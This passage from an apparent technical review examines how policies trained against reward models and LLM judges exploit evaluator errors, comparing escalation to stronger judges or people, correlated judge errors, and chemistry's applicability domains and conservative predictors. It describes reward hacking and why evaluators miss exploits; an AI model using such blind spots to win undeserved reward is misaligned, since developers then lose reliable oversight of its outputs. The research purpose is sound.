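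That test set does not show whether the reward model became better at judging the policy's new outputs, and the reward model may not recognise an exploit. If a trick earns the highest score in its group, the method labels it as the preferred response and trains the reward model to favour it more. This training can reduce errors caused by changes in how the policy represents its outputs, but it cannot correct wrong judgements of quality because it provides no independent evidence about whether the outputs are good.

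### Choosing which outputs people label

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, select outputs for labelling by looking for conflict between the reward model and the policy. They sample eight responses to a prompt and compute for each one

$$\left|\frac{r-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi$ the policy's probability for the response. The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ are those of the eight responses. A response whose reward is two standard deviations above average, but whose log probability is one below, has a conflict of 3. Their method, SHF-CAS, requests labels for prompts where the average conflict is high and the two rankings disagree. It then retrains the reward model on those labels and the policy on the new rewards.

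In their experiments, reward models and GPT-4o supplied the "human" feedback. The policy and the reward model each knew about different categories of harm, or had learned helpfulness mostly from different data. These are the results with the strictest conflict threshold and labels from reward models:

| Task | No new labels | Random responses labelled | High-conflict responses labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
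| Safety (lower is better) | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

In the main results, high-conflict responses were more useful than the same number of random ones at every threshold. Liu and colleagues also report that a stricter threshold gave better results with fewer labels, which they attribute to how the responses were selected. But results with random responses also improved with fewer labels, from 2.27 to −0.64 on safety and from 0.22 to 1.03 on helpfulness, so something other than the selection must explain part of the trend.

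Conflict between the policy and the evaluator is a sensible signal for finding outputs that the policy gives a low probability but the evaluator scores too highly. Length alone can also cause conflict, because longer responses usually have a lower total probability and many reward models score them higher. The method assumes that agreement is mostly harmless because the starting policy is strong, so errors that the policy and the evaluator share go unlabelled. The main results cover only one round, so they do not show how quickly new conflicts would appear with further training.

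### What a training run would cost

A training run of 300 steps with 256 outputs each produces 76,800 outputs. If the evaluator abstains on 10% of them and a person needs two minutes to label each one, labelling takes 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. The delay may matter more than the wages, because training would pause at each step for about 51 minutes while one person labelled about 26 outputs.

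A strong LLM judge is much faster than a person. Xu and colleagues could send DeepSeek-R1 200 requests a minute. At that rate, 7,680 outputs would take 38 minutes. Comparing pairs takes longer than scoring outputs one at a time. If outputs are compared within groups of eight, the run contains 268,800 pairs, and judging a tenth of them would take the LLM over two hours and a person 896 hours.

The share of unscored outputs may not stay at 10% as the policy changes. If it rose steadily to 50%, a person would need 768 hours to label them all. But if most of the unscored outputs use the same trick, a developer could label a few dozen to show that the trick is bad, then use a simple rule to reject the other outputs that use it.

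People can also label outputs outside the training loop. The developer drops unscored outputs from the current update, has people label a sample, and uses the labels only to retrain the evaluator. Labelling a tenth of the unscored outputs would take about 26 hours. Checking a random 1% of the scored outputs would take another 23 hours. If an exploit made up 1% of the scored outputs, this check would probably find several examples of it.

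### Is the next evaluator any better?

Escalation improves a verdict only if the next evaluator is more likely to be right about that particular output. In the standard form of this rule, given by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, a model should defer to an expert when the expert is at least as likely to be correct as the model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also requires the expert's expected advantage to meet a threshold that accounts for the cost of deferring.

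Suppose an evaluator misjudges 100 of 1,000 outputs, and the next evaluator misjudges 20% of whatever it receives. If the system sends the next evaluator 200 outputs that include 80 of the misjudged ones, the total number of errors falls to 60, with 20 among the outputs it kept and 40 from the next evaluator. If it sends 200 at random, they include only 20 of the misjudged ones, and the total rises to 120.

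A stronger judge may also repeat the weaker one's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two classifiers with LLM judges that cost 16 to 357 times as much. When a classifier called Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Asking those judges to check Jev's confident verdicts would therefore have caught few of the mistakes.

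They also simulated sending uncertain verdicts on to an LLM judge. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct labels, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. With more expensive LLM judges, the largest gain was 1.7 points. Some of the shared errors may reflect rating conventions that the human raters followed but the judges had no information about. Escalation still cost less than using an LLM judge for everything.

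Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a more favourable combination. On comparisons from RewardBench, three frontier judges from different companies were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Between frontier judges and small open-weight ones, the correlation was only 0.07. For judges with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and error correlation $\rho$, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

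$$e_2+\rho\sqrt{\frac{e_2(1-e_2)(1-e_1)}{e_1}}$$

At average error rates, a frontier judge would repeat about 60% of another frontier judge's errors but only about 14% of a small judge's. Escalating from a small judge to a frontier judge is therefore much more promising than escalating from one frontier judge to another. But the benefit depends on the task. On a set of safety comparisons, frontier judges averaged 68% accuracy and small judges 65%, so escalation would have gained little.

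A judge may also miss errors because it is similar to the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect is strongest for models from the same provider or family. Using a judge built from the same base model as the policy would therefore be risky. Using models from different developers does not guarantee different errors, as Yue and Vance's five-judge vote showed.

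A stronger evaluator can stop an exploit without being perfect. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits spread when the judge accepted them more often than it accepted the policy's responses on average. If the judge had abstained on an exploit and a stronger judge had accepted it less often than that average, GRPO would have made the exploit rarer. But if the stronger judge had accepted it as often as the weaker one did, the extra evaluation would not have prevented the exploit.

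### People and unfamiliar outputs

A person can look up a claim or run a piece of code, which gives them evidence that a judge reading only the text does not have. But people also have to judge unfamiliar outputs, and these experiments do not measure how well they do it, because Wolf et al. and Liu et al. used models in place of annotators and Xu et al. escalated to another model.

Annotators often disagree even on ordinary responses, and a new style of answer could easily make the task harder. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. Using three people would triple the labelling time in the example to 768 hours. Voting would help less if the same confident but wrong explanation impressed all three.

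Human reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, cited by Mou and colleagues, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This is evidence about fatigue rather than unfamiliar cases, but a long queue of unscored outputs could tire reviewers in the same way. Mou and colleagues' method tracks an expert's recent record and defers to the expert less when their performance drops. In tests with simulated experts, it does better than methods that ignore time. In practice, it can learn about a person's accuracy only from escalated cases that someone later verifies, so a developer would need to include some outputs with known answers in the queue.

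### A router that makes mistakes

A router, called a rejector in research on learning to defer, is the rule that assigns each output to an evaluator. It can be a simple threshold or a trained model. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) warn that a poorly fitted rejector can undermine the system even if the model and the expert are both good. They use conformal prediction to let the router return "defer", "do not defer" or both. When it returns both, it cannot reliably choose between the evaluators, and a developer could leave the output unscored or use both evaluators.

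Adding evaluators can make the router harder to train. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) shows that a router trained to choose among several experts tends to fit its data poorly because of how the training loss combines the experts. With a single expert, the same problem arises only under additional assumptions. A developer with a small judge, a large judge and a team of annotators may do better to put them in a fixed order and set one threshold at a time, as Jung and colleagues do in their certified cascade.

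Optimisation can also make a good router worse, because training favours bad outputs that the router fails to escalate, just as it favours those that a detector misses. The number of escalations would then fall, as it would if the evaluator had improved. Gold labels on a random sample of the outputs that the router kept would distinguish the two cases.

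## Refusing to score in molecular design

Chemists had an explicit rule for distrusting an evaluator on unfamiliar inputs well before developers trained language models against reward models. Making and testing a molecule is slow and expensive, so drug designers first predict its properties from its structure using quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which learn from molecules that laboratories have already tested. Here the QSAR model is the evaluator, the program that designs new molecules is the policy, and the laboratory result is the gold score.

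### The applicability domain

A predictor's applicability domain is the range of molecules for which its predictions are considered reliable. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, made it a formal expectation for models that regulators consider. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list "a defined domain of applicability" alongside items such as an unambiguous algorithm and measures of accuracy. According to an explanatory note, the domain is needed because these models simplify chemistry and can predict reliably only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action. The OECD's 2023 checklist for assessing models still includes the domain. The principle does not prescribe how to define the domain, or what to do with a molecule outside it.

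A common definition uses Tanimoto similarity. Software converts each molecule into a fingerprint, typically a list of 1,024 or 2,048 bits that record which small arrangements of atoms it contains. If a new molecule $x$ has $a$ active bits, a training molecule $t$ has $b$, and they share $c$, then, as *Machine learning prediction of bile salt export pump inhibition* (2026) sets out, their similarity is

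$$T(x,t)=\frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

The similarity between two fingerprints is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A new molecule is inside the domain if its similarity to the nearest training molecule reaches a threshold.

Chemists agree more on the similarity formula than on the threshold. *Machine learning-based prediction of SARS-CoV-2 bioactivity* (2026) uses a minimum similarity of 0.40, and *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR* (2025) uses 0.5. If a molecule with 40 active bits shares 28 of them with its nearest training molecule, which has 50, the similarity is 0.45, so the first rule would accept it and the second would reject it. *An Explainable 2D-QSAR Machine Learning Approach for Predicting COX-2 Inhibitory Activity* (2026) averages the similarity to the five nearest training molecules and sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the training molecules'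 own averages. This threshold adapts to the data, but it is lowest when the training set is very varied and the nearest examples are furthest away.

None of these thresholds comes with an error rate. The SARS-CoV-2 predictor had 243 of 265 compounds (91.7%) inside its domain, but this coverage does not measure how often the predictions were right. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* (2025) describes a more informative check, which sorts test molecules into bands by their distance from the training set and measures accuracy in each band. *Explicit applicability domain calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) reports that leading uncertainty estimates for QSAR models work less well on compounds from a new distribution, and that explicit domain calculations can complement them by helping to show when this has happened.

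### When a generator optimises a predictor

Most compounds on an existing list may fall inside the domain, but a program that searches for high predictions can leave it. According to *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), from the drug-design company Iktos, molecules that such programs propose are often inactive when synthesised and tested, mostly because of overoptimisation. The same problem appeared in *PairIT* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer that modifies a starting molecule. Without a penalty for dissimilarity, the transformer converged on molecules that exploited the predictor's errors and had almost nothing in common with the starting molecule. Rejecting any molecule whose similarity to the starting one was below 0.2 worked about as well as the penalty, though it slightly lowered predicted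 activity. However, this rule, like a KL penalty, measures distance from the starting point rather than from the predictor's training data.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for this kind of failure without a laboratory. They took three small public datasets of molecules tested against a protein, split each in half and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active:

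- an optimisation model, trained on the first half
- a model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed
- a data control, trained on the second half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that predicted activity. Three generators then searched for molecules with high scores from the optimisation model. That score kept rising, while both control scores ended up below it on average and sometimes fell during the search. Chemists usually treat such classifiers as interchangeable, so Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one model and its data. They suggested ending the search when the control scores stop rising, although this means setting aside part of an already small dataset.

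### Is the generator at fault?

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, question an assumption behind that conclusion. The classifiers must agree about high-scoring molecules to begin with for the gap to show that the generator caused a failure. To test for this agreement, they held out a tenth of the molecules in each dataset and added close variants of them to get smoother estimates.

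The classifiers already disagreed on held-out molecules. On one dataset, the held-out molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. A generator that only found more molecules like these would therefore also show a large gap between the two scores. Langevin and colleagues calculated the range of control scores to expect at each optimisation score, and the control scores during generation did not fall below that range.

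This is largely the regressional effect of Goodhart's law, which a better predictor can reduce but an applicability domain cannot prevent. The predictors had little data to learn from. Each dataset contained only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, and some of the recorded activities were questionable.

Langevin and colleagues repeated the test on two tasks where the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules, and the gap nearly disappeared. They used a more cautious random forest for one task, and for the other they split pairs of similar molecules between the two halves of the data. They also started the generators from the held-out molecules instead of random molecules in a public database, because starting elsewhere introduces a shift away from the predictor's data. The new starting point may account for some of the improvement, and the result supports keeping a generator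 near familiar molecules.

Langevin and colleagues state in their reply that generators may still exploit biases. Their comparison also has no data above the highest held-out score, the range a successful generator would reach. Even when the classifiers agreed, some of the generated molecules were poor drug candidates, with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. A second predictor can share the first one's errors, as the members of a reward-model ensemble do. Pairing similar molecules across the two halves of the data makes this more likely, because both classifiers then learn from nearly the same examples.

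A Tanimoto threshold might not catch the repeated rings either. The fingerprints it relies on record whether an arrangement of atoms occurs, not how often, so repeating a familiar ring may change few bits.

### Several domains at once

A useful drug must satisfy several requirements, and each predictor has its own training set and so its own domain. If the thresholds that define these domains are strict, the domains may not overlap, but if they are loose, the predictions become unreliable. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents DyRAMO, a method for choosing the thresholds.

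For predictor $i$, let $s_i$ be the molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and $\rho_i$ the threshold, which they call the reliability level. The predicted property is converted into a desirability $v_i$ between 0 and 1, with a weight $w_i$. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i}&\text{if }s_i\ge\rho_i\text{ for every }i\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

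With equal weights, desirabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a reward of 0.80. If the molecule falls just below one predictor's threshold, the reward drops to 0, the lowest possible, even if the molecule is well inside the other two predictors' domains. DyRAMO therefore treats an unscored molecule as a complete failure.

That rule is less risky here than in GRPO, where it can train a policy to abandon a whole category of correct answers. DyRAMO's generator has a neural network, which generates ways to continue a partly written molecule, and a tree search, which favours branches with high rewards. A zero steers the search away from a branch but does not retrain the network. The main drawback is that the search may miss good molecules outside the domains.

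To choose the thresholds, DyRAMO repeatedly picks a set of them, runs the generator and evaluates the result with

$$\mathrm{DSS}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}S_i(\rho_i)\right)^{1/n}\times R_{\text{top 10\%}}$$

where $S_i$ converts each threshold into a value between 0 and 1, with stricter thresholds generally scoring higher, and $R_{\text{top 10\%}}$ is the average reward of the best tenth of the molecules. If the domains do not overlap, every reward is 0 and so is the DSS. With three predictors and about 80 possible thresholds for each, there are roughly half a million combinations. DyRAMO tries 10 at random, then uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising combinations from earlier results, to choose 30 more.

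Yoshizawa and colleagues used it to design inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. The three predictors covered EGFR inhibition, stability in the body and ability to cross cell membranes, and the chosen thresholds were 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. The DSS reached about 0.38, compared with 0 to 0.2 for randomly chosen thresholds. The best designs had good predicted properties and contained a ring structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors. Without the domains, the generator also found molecules with high predicted values, but they were very unlike the training data and known inhibitors.

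That contrast arises partly because a similarity threshold forces the designs to resemble the training molecules. The rediscovered drugs are better evidence. After Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, DyRAMO produced one of them, gefitinib. In another test they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the datasets, and DyRAMO reproduced some known inhibitors with strong measured activity. However, the network that proposes molecules was trained on 224,153 molecules from a public database, which may have included these drugs. The paper gives only predicted values for the new designs.

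DyRAMO's method of choosing thresholds has a weakness, because the DSS includes the predicted reward. Suppose all three thresholds have a scaled value of 0.8 and the best molecules average a reward of 0.5, which gives a DSS of 0.40. If loosening one threshold lowers its scaled value to 0.6 but raises the average reward to 0.6, the DSS rises to 0.44. DyRAMO would choose the looser threshold even if the extra reward came entirely from overrated molecules. A threshold certified on labelled examples would depend on measured errors instead.

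More predictors make the compromise harder. In a test with 13 properties, most of the chosen thresholds were low. Users can prioritise one property, and doing so for EGFR inhibition raised its average threshold from 0.53 to 0.63. Yoshizawa and colleagues also warn about activity cliffs, where a small change in structure greatly changes a molecule's activity. Near a cliff, similarity to a training molecule does not indicate that a prediction is reliable.

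### Lowering predictions instead

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, take a different approach, in which the predictor scores every design but learns to give lower values to unfamiliar ones. During training, they start from known designs and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that raises the predicted value. This imitates what an optimiser would later do, and it finds designs that the predictor may overrate. Training then minimises

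$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the predictor, $D$ the dataset with measured values $y$, and $\mu$ the distribution of the adjusted designs. The first term lowers predictions for the adjusted designs and raises them for known ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. The last term fits the predictor to the data in the usual way. The final search takes 50 steps, the same number as the training procedure, so that it stays where the predictor was trained to give conservative predictions.

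Trabucco and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average prediction for the adjusted designs is no higher than their true average value. The proof assumes an idealised neural network and a true value that changes smoothly with the design. The bound applies only to the average, so individual designs can still be overrated. In practice they set $\alpha$ indirectly, by limiting how far the average prediction for adjusted designs may exceed the average for known ones, so $\alpha$ may be smaller than the proof requires.

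They tested the method on seven design problems, none involving small drug-like molecules. It had the best average score, 0.985 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, an ensemble that averaged its predictions. On one robot-design task, optimising an ordinary predictor gave a score of 0.29, worse than the best design already in the dataset (0.57), while the conservative predictor led to a better design than that one. But on the three tasks with protein or DNA sequences, the closest to chemistry, it made little difference:

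| Task | Best in dataset | Ordinary predictor | Conservative predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.945 |
| DNA for protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.699 |

These figures are for the best of 128 designs, so they do not show how many of the other 127 the predictor overrated.

Conservative training lowers predictions for the adjusted designs whether or not those designs are better. Suppose a familiar design has a value of 7, and an unfamiliar one has a true value of 9 but a lowered prediction of 6. The optimiser would choose the familiar design, and nothing would mark the other as worth testing. An evaluator that refused to score the unfamiliar design could send it to a laboratory instead. Lowered scores do still rank the unfamiliar designs, though, whereas DyRAMO gives them all zero.

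### What carries over to language

The simplest practice to copy is stating the domain. A developer who releases a reward model could say which kinds of prompt and response it was trained on, which language models wrote the responses, and how accuracy changes with distance from those examples. An LLM judge's training text is too broad to serve as a reference set, so its domain would have to be defined by the examples used to check the judge.

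Measuring the distance is harder for text than for molecules. Chemists disagree about thresholds, but they share a standard way to compare structures, and language has no equally accepted measure. Counting shared words would treat a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign as almost identical, and would treat two correct proofs in different words as unrelated. The first case resembles an activity cliff and is common in mathematics and code, where one character can decide whether an answer is right. Embeddings can capture some paraphrases, but they depend on the model that produced them and may miss the same errors.

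Chemists can also test molecules in the laboratory, independently of the predictor. A test can show that a refused molecule works, and adding the result to the training set extends the predictor's domain. Protein designers can also use such measurements for conformal prediction. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest physics-based simulation as another check on molecules with unreliable predictions, since it does not rely on similar molecules in a dataset. For some language tasks, running code against thorough tests or checking a formal proof can provide an independent check. For open-ended advice, the available check is usually a person or another model, and either may be misled by the same features as the first evaluator.
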